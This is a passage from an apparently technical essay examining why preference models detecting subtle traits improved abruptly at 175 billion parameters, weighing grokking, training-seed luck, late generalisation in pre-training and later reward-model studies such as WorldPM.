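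The number of passes through the data is a bigger problem for this view. In the arithmetic experiments, networks saw the same examples repeatedly, from a few dozen times or fewer in Song and Ye's larger networks to many thousands of times in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. If the preference models saw each comparison once, as was typical at Anthropic, every comparison was new to the model, so the training accuracy measured during the run was a test of generalisation. A model may remember some examples after one exposure, but it would have little opportunity to memorise the whole set first and generalise later. This objection is strong but not conclusive, because the actual number of passes is unknown.

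The smaller models probably had capacity to spare too. If every label were a simple choice between two responses, all 98,777 labels would contain at most 98,777 bits. At Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, about 126,000 parameters could store them. The smallest preference model had 6.4 billion, roughly 50,000 times as many. This estimate is rough because the figure comes from tiny networks, a pre-trained model already uses much of its capacity, and probabilities contain more information than simple choices. Still, the error would have to be enormous for the labels to fit in a model with 175 billion parameters but not in one with 52 billion.

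The effect of the response-generating model seems to fit the grokking account better. When the 175-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, the preference models did not become especially good at any size. If the labels on those responses mostly reflected things other than the traits, a larger model had no useful rule to find, and a network trained on random labels can only memorise them. But almost any explanation of the jump would predict poor results from labels that do not track the traits. High training accuracy on those labels alongside the poor test results would distinguish the grokking account from the others, but the paper doesn't report training accuracy.

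The conflicting principles for self-identity weakly resemble the experiment with random subtraction answers. Because the principle was chosen at random, part of the label was unpredictable from the question and the responses, and a preference model could match that part only by memorising it. This might explain why self-identity needed the largest model, but it doesn't explain the lag on self-replication, where the paper reports no such conflict.

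Researchers could test the grokking account by varying the number of comparisons. If 98,777 comparisons were below the critical size for the 52-billion-parameter model but above it for the largest, training the smaller model on several times as many of the same quality should make it generalise too. The largest model should fail to generalise if trained on few enough. Researchers could also adapt Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiment, which would take less compute. They would take the finished 175-billion-parameter preference model and keep training it, with weight decay, on a small part of its original data. If its accuracy on that part stayed high while its win rate on the traits fell sharply, that would be much better evidence of grokking than the shape of the original curve.

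## The view that training luck explains the jump

The explanations so far assume that another training run at the same size would give a preference model much the same win rate. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training models of the same size up to 250 times with different seeds. On several tasks, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. A curve with one run per size can therefore jump simply because one model fell into the group that failed and the next larger model fell into the group that succeeded.

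### Runs that split into two groups

In one task, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer, and trained 200 models at each size. None of the smallest models could add the 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes, the models' accuracies clustered around one high value and one low value.

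As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from low to high. Someone who trains a single model at each size will usually get close to the most common result, and so will probably see a jump.

Pre-training large language models hundreds of times was impractical, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, 80 versions of the smaller model split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or above. Guessing gives 25%, so the lower group wasn't answering in the required format. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better. The split therefore partly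 reflects format, and a preference model can't fail in the same way because it only scores answers it is given.

A grammar task is closer to the trait experiments. Models learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct rule and a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, but the test sentences fit only the correct rule. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A preference model could similarly learn either the trait or a more superficial difference between the responses if its training comparisons fit both.

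The runs also form two groups when measured by the loss on answers, so right-or-wrong scoring does not explain the split. For addition, the researchers measured the loss on the worst token in each answer. For MMLU, a statistical test on the answer loss rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text did form one smooth peak, so ordinary variation in training doesn't always produce clusters.

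Model size still mattered in these experiments. In a counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on sequences of the length they were trained on, but none could handle longer ones, however wide the layer was. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers as depth increased, and at two attention heads per layer as width increased. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. Above the minimum, increasing model size usually just raised the chance of success. If the traits work the same way, some preference models with 52 billion parameters would detect them well, and Anthropic happened to train one that didn't.

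### How gradual odds can produce a jump

Suppose a preference model either learns to detect the traits and gets a 90% win rate, or fails to and gets 50%. Suppose also that its chance of learning them rises in equal steps from 10% at the smallest size to 70% at the largest. The model sizes in the table come from the 2023 experiments, but the chances are invented.

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average win rate over many runs | Chance of a single clean jump at this size |
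|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 10% | 54% | – |
| 13 billion | 25% | 60% | 3% |
| 22 billion | 40% | 66% | 10% |
| 52 billion | 55% | 72% | 16% |
| 175 billion | 70% | 78% | 13% |

The average win rate rises by 6 points at every step. But with one run per size, a clean jump at the last size needs four failures followed by a success, which has a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 \times 0.45 \times 0.7 \approx 0.128.$$

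About one experiment in eight would produce a flat line and then a jump at 175 billion parameters. About 42% would show a clean jump at some model size. In slightly more than half, at least one model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

The result depends on the assumed odds. Suppose the chances of success rose more steeply, at 2, 5, 15, 45 and 90%, but still gave the 52-billion-parameter model a decent chance. Then 39% of experiments would show the jump at the last size, and luck would have to explain little more than one failure at 52 billion parameters.

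Using the same seed at every size would not remove this problem. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights that one seed produces in networks of different sizes are not meaningfully related. Repeating the training does help. If each training run of a model with 52 billion parameters had a 55% chance of success, five independent runs would all fail less than 2% of the time.

Changes in the odds that a training run succeeds can also make larger models look worse. In the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs improved throughout, but fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths. The trait preference models did not improve consistently with size either, and variation between runs could easily explain the cases where a larger model did slightly worse.

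### Sampling error and training variation

The choice of test items is a much smaller source of luck. If a model wins a proportion p of n independent items, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either way is about 3 points. The average over all nine trait sets, with 8,953 items in total, would have a standard error of about half a point. The items aren't fully independent, since many express similar ideas, so the real errors are probably somewhat larger.

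Training the same model again could change its score by more than the sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for a fine-tuned language model on a benchmark of about 1,000 items, sampling error was ±3.4 points and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Variation on that scale could easily produce small bumps in the 2023 curves, but probably not a rise of 30 points.

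Fine-tuning sometimes fails much more badly. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, as a classifier with ten different seeds. On one dataset, its accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. One run correctly identified no positive examples. A similar failure at 52 billion parameters would lower all nine trait curves.

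Reward models seem more stable, at least on familiar data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, five times at each size. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On new examples similar to the training data, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.2 points. For the largest models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 69.2%, plus or minus 0.6.

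The reward models disagreed more about responses that differed from their training data, especially when the models came from different pre-training runs. When two such models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time in both the summarisation and the chat task. Their win rates on a fixed test might vary less, since a tiny change in scores can alter which of 16 similar responses comes first. But the trait tests also differ from the training comparisons, so the models' stable accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that their trait results would be stable.

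*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial variation even when reward models share nearly all their parameters. The researchers trained ten scoring components on the same frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. The ten scores for the same response typically had a variance above 3, or a standard deviation above 1.7 points. Some of this variation may be harmless, since only differences between responses' scores affect a model's choices. The variance of those differences would be more informative.

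The reward models in both studies have at most about 3 billion parameters, one seventeenth the size at which the trait preference model lagged. The studies make it plausible that a single run could be misleading, but they do not provide an error bar for the 2023 curves.

### How independent the repeated jumps were

The best evidence against luck is that the jump recurred. Kundu and colleagues saw it again with responses from the 22-billion-parameter model and with both kinds of good-for-humanity preference model. With the original models, that makes four series, each with different training data. If the series were independent and each had the one-in-eight chance from the table, all four would jump at the last size about once in 3,800 experiments.

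But the series were probably not independent, because the paper mentions no second pre-trained model at any size. Pre-training a model with 175 billion parameters is so expensive that researchers would rarely do it twice to compare seeds. If success depended entirely on luck in pre-training, the four series would succeed or fail together, and the chance of seeing all four jumps would still be one in eight. The real chance could be anywhere between that and the figure for independent series, depending on how much of the luck comes from pre-training.

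Training luck explains most of the jump in at least one setting. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned from statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing the coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the main test mixed the two regions.

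The pre-training losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pre-trained models 14 times each, with the data in different orders. Results varied a lot across these runs only for borderline models. For clearly good and clearly bad models, changing the data order had much less effect than changing the pre-training seed.

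Many of the models that failed the mixed test still did well on new questions like those they were trained on. So a 52-billion-parameter model with an unlucky seed could have had a normal pre-training loss and learned its comparisons properly, yet failed when the test changed. That would fit the results of the smaller good-for-humanity models, which did better on ordinary harmlessness than on most of the traits. However, the models in the city experiment had only six layers, and a much larger model trained on ordinary text may depend far less on its seed.

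Fine-tuning luck can matter too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) took five versions of the language model BERT, each pre-trained with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each 20 times. The models' reliance on stereotypes as a shortcut varied with both the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reward models keep quirks from pre-training. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, on identical comparisons. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama model ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma model did, and words about love and friendship lower. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised.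 Removing most of it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more, roughly as many as the trait preference models had.

Most of the trait tests also use one-word answers, so a bias toward "No" from pre-training could plausibly survive in the same way. If it were stronger in the 52-billion-parameter model than in the largest one, it could lower the smaller model's win rates in all four series. But Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seeds, so comparing them shows that quirks can persist through preference training, not how large a quirk chance alone would produce. The same caution applies to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which found that choosing a different pre-trained model of similar size could improve results on a standard test of reward models by up to about 14%.

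Pre-training luck can't fully explain the result at 175 billion parameters, where success also depended on which model wrote the responses. But at 52 billion parameters, bad luck in pre-training is harder to rule out than bad luck in fine-tuning, which would have had to recur in several series. Fine-tuning the same model again with new seeds would not settle this, because every run would inherit any weakness from pre-training. The decisive experiment would pre-train several 52-billion-parameter models with different seeds, fine-tune each on the original comparisons, and plot every win rate separately. If some matched the 175-billion-parameter model, the claim that the task "necessarily requires" a larger model would be wrong.

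## Whether language models generalise late during training

Preference models start out as language models, so grokking could have happened during pre-training, before the 2023 researchers trained the models on any comparisons. The 175-billion-parameter model might have reached a late stage of learning that the 52-billion-parameter model had not. That is plausible only if language models generalise late in ordinary pre-training, where they see most of their text once.

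### Memorisation in a single pass

In the arithmetic experiments, a network had memorised its training equations if it got those right and the others wrong. In pre-training, almost every batch of text is new, so the loss on a batch before the model updates its weights already measures performance on unseen text. The model never reaches a point where it has fitted a fixed set of examples but fails on similar ones.

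The tests also differ from the training task. A model learns to predict the next token of web pages and books, and researchers then test it on maths problems or exam questions. If its score improves late in training, it may have generalised late from text it had already learned, or it may have needed more text of the relevant kind.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, describe a late improvement that is hard to classify. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they joined 50 sequences of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether the model completed it correctly. The training loss settled after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

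Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, but the model had no set of random sequences to memorise. On ordinary text, its ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens. It learned to do something similar with meaningless strings, which look nothing like web text, much later. The format also changed for the trait preference models, from full replies to what was usually a bare "Yes" or "No". The copying results suggest that extending a skill to an unfamiliar format can take much longer than learning the skill itself.

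### Delays in a model with 7 billion parameters

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for late generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved during pre-training. They used ten copies, spaced roughly evenly from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), they took 10,000 texts from the training data and compared the model's loss on them with its scores on a standard benchmark. Because the saved copies followed instructions poorly, Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each one lightly before testing it.

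The usual definition of grokking doesn't fit, so Li and colleagues adapted it. They count a training text as memorised once its average loss per token is below a cut-off and stays within 0.05 of its final value. They chose the cut-off for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the last saved copy of the model. They count a test item as learned once the model gets it right consistently, with at most one later mistake.

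In all four domains, benchmark performance began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a fair number of texts. Mathematics and code required many more memorised texts than commonsense and chemistry did. To measure individual delays, the researchers grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and test items by when it learned them. They then matched the groups by similarity of content. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), gives the delays for four matched pairs in mathematics:

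| Training texts memorised at step | Matched problems learned at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The longest delay is 44% of the run, but the timing is coarse because the saved copies are about 120,000 steps apart. The model could have learned the problems in the top row at any time between steps 5,000 and 125,000, so the delay for those problems could be close to zero.

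"Memorised" also overstates what the model had done. To check whether the cut-off mattered, Li and colleagues tried values from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry texts. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²) on geometric average, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A model that had learned a text by heart would give the right tokens much higher probabilities.

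By step 5,000 the model had completed less than 0.5% of its training, so if the texts came in roughly random order, it had seen almost none of the texts it had supposedly memorised by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. So the delay here is mostly between predicting a kind of text fairly well and solving related problems.

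Grouping test items by when the model started getting them right makes the improvement look more abrupt. If someone tosses many coins ten times each and keeps those that land tails on the sixth toss and heads on the last four, the chosen coins will average 50% heads for the first five tosses, then 0%, then 100%, although nothing about the coins has changed. Similarly, a group of test items chosen because the model got them right from step 615,000 onwards will show a leap at that step. The model surely learned some mathematics, but these curves can't show how suddenly.

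### Expert pathways

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that assigns each expert a weight. For each text, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily weighted experts in every layer, stopping once those experts accounted for 70% of the routing weight. They call this list the text's pathway.

They then tracked two properties of the pathways. Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's, so two texts that use the same experts except for one have a distance of about 1. Pathway consistency is how similar a text's chosen experts are from one layer to the next. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the pathway distance between those texts fell and their pathway consistency rose. The researchers think the model was finding computations that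 related texts could share.

A control supports part of this interpretation. Distances between mathematics texts and code texts rose and fell with no steady trend, so the routing wasn't becoming more uniform everywhere. The change was strongest in the early layers, but in the last layer the pathways moved further apart.

Both measures use only training texts, yet they followed benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four domains, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. The correlation for validation loss ranged from −0.58 to 0.55. If this holds for other models, developers could monitor generalisation without a test set.

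However, these correlations come from fewer than ten saved copies, because the researchers left out those from before accuracy began to rise. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly. The number of training steps might correlate nearly as well, so it would be a useful baseline. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this kind of problem with a deliberately silly theory. They round a network's parameters, count the prime numbers among them, and show that the count follows test performance during grokking.

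Li and colleagues found the same routing changes in a much smaller model, which had 55 million parameters and was trained on about 25 billion tokens. Its pathway measures also correlated strongly with accuracy on four commonsense benchmarks. But they report no delays for this model, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models generalise later or earlier. They also prove that simpler routing can improve generalisation in a one-layer model, but they assume in the proof that the routing never changes.

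### Grammar with and without familiar phrases

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise the OLMoE study for relying on training loss without a validation set. They also point out that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pre-training. They instead test models without fine-tuning and construct a substitute for the missing validation set.

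The study used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. From each sentence, the researchers took the shortest phrase that contains the difference and the words needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. Exposed pairs stood in for training data, and the rest stood in for validation data.

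The main model had 60 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. Muckatira and colleagues trained it three times with different seeds, saving a copy every 100 steps. The delay is the number of steps between the model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

| Phenomenon | Contrast | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Delay in each run, in steps |
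|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, verb changed | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, subject changed | students perform / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms | mushroom went / mushroom gone | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" | There is soon to / There is willing to | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

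To test whether group sizes alone could explain these delays, the researchers randomly regrouped the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the sizes the same. The random groups rarely produced delays as long as the real ones. The delay was statistically significant in at least two runs for each of the five phenomena.

These five sets were selected from the 67 sets of pairs in BLiMP, most of which were too easy or too hard for models at this stage of training. Six met all the study's criteria, and the researchers then dropped one because it showed no delay in any run. Finding a delay in five out of six is still a good result, but it is weak evidence about the other 61 sets. Some of those might have had longer delays, since the researchers excluded sets on which unexposed accuracy never reached 80%.

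Common words may also explain the delay better than memorised phrases do. The words in a phrase that appears in 200 million tokens are usually more common than those in a phrase that doesn't. Models could do better on exposed pairs because they have learned those words well, even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference. Random regrouping mixes common and rare words in both groups, so it can't rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues cite Ruzzetti and colleagues (2026), who found that word frequency has little effect on grammar tests, but that result is for fully trained models.

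Another reason for doubt is that the researchers counted a pair as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps. A model could therefore pass an "exposed" pair at step 500 even if the phrase first appeared at step 1,900. A cleaner experiment would remove randomly chosen phrases from the training text and compare them with equally common phrases left in.

The improvement on unexposed pairs wasn't especially sudden either. In one run, accuracy on the sentences with "there" reached 70% at step 800, 75% at step 1,100 and 80% at step 1,400. The researchers also measured the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, which works like the margin of a preference model. On determiner–noun agreement, it changed as follows:

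| Step | Average difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.34 | 17% |
| 300 | −1.61 | 28% |
| 400 | −0.82 | 44% |
| 500 | +0.23 | 70% |
| 600 | +0.57 | 72% |
| 2,000 | +3.12 | 90% |

At step 400 the model still chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one, but it had already made about half the progress it would make by step 600. Average margins for the smaller preference models might have shown similar progress.

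### Changes inside the grammar models

Muckatira and colleagues also examined the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each token. For each pair, they subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's state from the grammatical sentence's state. They averaged these differences over the exposed pairs to get a single direction. They then tested whether this direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs. The separation clearly improved with training for three of the five phenomena. Irregular past forms were already separable early on, and separation for subject–verb agreement with a changed subject stayed closer to chance.

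The differences between good and bad sentences also spread over more independent directions during training. Attention changed more locally, in different heads for different grammatical phenomena. For determiner–noun agreement, one head came to focus on the determiner when it reached the noun, and the share of its attention on that word rose by about 80 percentage points. The models therefore probably learned something about each kind of grammar, rather than merely becoming more confident.

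Another of their measures is less convincing. The number of bits needed to encode the unexposed phrases fell mostly during the delay and changed little afterwards, which they interpret as the model learning the grammatical pattern. But the model was also improving overall during that time. Its training loss fell by 2.68 between steps 100 and 600, and by only 0.91 over the next 1,400 steps.

On most of the phenomena, a model with 35 million parameters reached 80% on the unexposed pairs earlier than one with 130 million. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that having less capacity may force a model to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the larger model with half the learning rate, which could easily have slowed it down, so the comparison isn't good evidence that either smaller or larger models generalise first.

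### The objection that grokking is rare in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case of little practical concern. It typically occurs on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. They write that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers had produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the starting weights, as Liu and colleagues did with handwritten digits and film reviews. They add that the effect often looks much less striking when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy.

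Neither pre-training study mentions enlarged starting weights. OLMoE's developers trained it as a practical language model, and the grammar models learned from ordinary web text. So if the delays in these studies are grokking, grokking doesn't require unusual initialisation.

Whether they are grokking is much less clear. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers usually consider a result more "grokking-like" if the gap is long, training performance is nearly perfect and test performance rises abruptly. The table compares the studies with the headline run of Power and colleagues:

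| | Modular division | OLMoE, mathematics | Grammar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Under 1,000 steps to fit, near 1,000,000 to generalise | 120,000 to 485,000 steps out of 1.1 million | 100 to 900 steps out of 2,000 |
| Training performance before the gap | Close to 100% | Low, stable loss on selected texts | 80% on exposed pairs |
| Rise in test performance | Steep | Steep, partly because of how items were chosen | Gradual |

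The OLMoE gaps are long, but neither study shows a model that had nearly mastered its training examples while failing on similar new ones, so the objection still holds for grokking in the strict sense. The studies do show that a language model's loss on a kind of text can be a poor predictor of when it will do well on a related test.

Repeated data would be a better place to look for late generalisation, because a model can memorise text it is trained on many times. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that when language models reuse training data, performance can fall after an early peak and later rise again. The paper calls this reminiscent of grokking, but leaves open whether the later rise comes from the model learning general patterns.

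### Three patterns called grokking

Researchers use "grokking" to describe at least three phenomena: late generalisation after memorisation, late learning of rare patterns, and a sudden fall in loss. These have different causes and would suggest different remedies for a preference model that performs poorly.

In the original sense of grokking, a model memorises its training examples and generalises only after further training on them. This doesn't guarantee a new way of reasoning. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that transformers follow identical reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and argues that grokking merely connects memorised facts to circuits that already exist. These results come from models that reuse the same parameters across layers, so they may not apply to standard language models.

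A model can learn rare patterns late in training without any memorisation. Suppose it needs 100 examples to learn any pattern. If a pattern appears once in every 100,000 tokens, the model learns it after 10 million tokens. If a pattern appears once in every 10 million tokens, the model needs a billion. The loss may look flat by then, as in the quantization model. Rarity probably explains much of the delay in the grammar models. It explains the copying results less well, because Lv and colleagues found that copying appeared after about 38,000 updates even when they halved or doubled the amount of text in each update.

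A sudden fall in loss differs from late generalisation because performance on training text and on new text can improve together. Olsson and colleagues saw this when induction heads formed, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The training loss curve showed a visible bump. Before it, loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 lower. This happened at a similar point in models of many sizes, so it would not by itself distinguish a larger model from a smaller one. The preference-model study *WorldPM* also reports a sudden fall in loss.

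Late learning of rare patterns seems the most plausible of the three explanations for the 2023 jump. If ordinary text rarely requires a model to notice a desire for more options, the 175-billion-parameter model could have learned to do so before pre-training ended, while the 52-billion-parameter model had not. More pre-training text that requires this should then help the smaller model, but repeating the 98,777 comparisons might not.

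Researchers with copies of both models saved at different stages of pre-training could test this by fine-tuning each copy on the original comparisons. If successive copies of the 52-billion-parameter model improved steadily on the traits through the end of pre-training, the model probably needed longer pre-training. If the largest model's copies improved only after its loss on relevant text had long been flat, that would look more like the delays in OLMoE.

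## Whether later preference models show the same jump

A limited search found no published attempt to repeat the 2023 experiments on subtle traits. But researchers have since trained preference models of several sizes for other purposes, and some used the kind of continuous measure that Kundu and colleagues left out. Their results give some idea of whether preference models usually improve in jumps as they grow, though they can't confirm or refute the trait jump.

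### Fifteen million forum comparisons

In the largest of these studies, Wang and colleagues trained a series of preference models called WorldPM on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with more net votes as better. An answer that the questioner had accepted got one extra upvote. This produced about 15 million comparisons, roughly 150 times as many as the trait preference models had.

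Forum votes were a fairly general source of preference data. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit or Quora, and StackExchange gave the best results on all five of their measures. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics section predicted general human preferences about as well.

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. All three used the same settings and saw each comparison once. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested each model on 12 sets of answer pairs, measuring the Bradley–Terry loss instead of a win rate. This gives each model a curve of test loss against the number of comparisons it had seen.

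### Objective tests and model size

The direction of those curves depended on the kind of test and, for one kind, on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Flawed answers (3 sets) | Objective answers (6 sets) | Subjective preferences (3 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Loss falls | No improvement on any set | Loss levels off or rises |
| 7 billion | Loss falls | Weak improvement on two sets, rising loss on some harder ones | Loss levels off or rises |
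| 72 billion | Loss falls | Loss falls on all six | Loss levels off or rises |

In the first group, one answer in each pair was off-topic, was incomplete or contained an inserted factual error. The loss fell as a power law of the number of comparisons at every model size. The objective tests cover programming, mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions, and one answer in each pair is verifiably correct. The subjective tests use the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, trained annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4.

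Wang and colleagues describe the objective results as emergence. These results resemble the 2023 jump, and right-or-wrong scoring can't have created them, because the researchers measured loss.

However, loss can also rise when a model becomes more confident, even if its choices stay the same. Suppose a model gets 70% of pairs right with a margin of 1 and the other 30% wrong with a margin of −1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every margin, the model still gets 70% right, but its loss rises to 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring all answers equally. The rising losses of the 7-billion-parameter model could therefore reflect growing confidence instead of worse judgement, though this probably isn't the main explanation. In a separate analysis of writing style, Wang and colleagues rescaled each model's margins to fit the test set, which should remove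 most of this effect, and they report that the main trends remained.

The bigger problem is that three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The largest model is about ten times the size of the second largest, a much larger ratio than that between 175 and 52 billion parameters. The number of objective tests with improving loss rises from zero to two to six, nearly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The results are compatible with a threshold above 7 billion parameters, but they fit gradual progress about as well.

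Size may also matter on these tests because they require specialist knowledge. To prefer the correct answer to a graduate-level science question, a preference model has to recognise it, and the smallest model may have lacked the knowledge to do so before preference training began. The trait tests need much less specialist knowledge, so a similar pattern on objective questions does little to explain why the smaller trait models struggled.

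WorldPM's safety results are closer to the subject of the 2023 experiments, and they don't show a late improvement. On a harmlessness test, the smallest model's loss fell with more training, the middle one's levelled off, and the largest one's rose. Wang and colleagues think the largest model became oversensitive to requests that merely sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a game. The trait preference models had also become less accurate on ordinary harmlessness comparisons as they grew.

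### How training data changes the value of size

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, both with and without training them on the forum data first. The table shows their average accuracy on five of the objective tests, after an adjustment for writing style.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Comparisons | 7B, no forum training | 72B, no forum training | 7B, with forum training | 72B, with forum training |
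|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 64.2% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 68.3% | 73.5% | 69.4% | 74.8% |

Without forum training, the larger model, which had ten times as many parameters, led by only about 1 point with the smallest dataset, and by about 4 and then 5 points with the larger ones. With forum training, it led by 5 to 6 points whichever dataset came next. The extra parameters therefore helped very little until the model had been trained on enough comparisons.

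The three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the experiment in the first row alone would have suggested that model size hardly matters for these tests. The 2023 results also suggest that training data matters, since preference models with 175 billion parameters detected the traits well or poorly depending on which model had written their training responses.

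### Longer answers and better answers

WorldPM also tracks a preference model as it unlearns the shortcut of favoring longer answers. Wang and colleagues split new comparisons from the forum by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% when the longer answer was preferred and 57% when the shorter one was. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data.

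Longer answers tend to get more votes, so length is a useful clue that a model can learn quickly. But the models relied on it too much, as their choices correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. The correlation between their choices and length fell with more training and larger models. This is a mild form of the competition between fast-learned and slow-learned patterns that produces grokking, but here the slower pattern improved gradually.

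The calculation used for the bias toward "No" also works for length. It converts accuracies of 82% and 57% to a sensitivity of about 0.55 and a bias toward longer answers of about 0.37. If both groups were equally large, a bias this small would lower overall accuracy by about 1 point. A bias toward "No" of similar strength could not have hidden much progress on the traits. The illustration needed a bias of 2, which is easier to imagine when the whole answer is one word.

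Length also affects the subjective tests. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues predicted each preference from

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z,$$

where D is the preference model's margin and Z lists the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. They chose the weights α and β to fit the labels in each test set as well as possible. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, except that it was still slightly behind on GPT-4's preferences. So judges who liked long answers had hidden part of the benefit of size. The adjustment did not make the loss fall with more training, and the researchers leave that question open.

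Even how much training worked best for the largest model depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues used copies of the model saved during training to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt. The choices were best after 0.6 million comparisons on Alpaca Eval, where a language model simply judges which output people would prefer, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard, where the judging model is told to value concise answers.

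### A sudden fall in loss at 12.6 million comparisons

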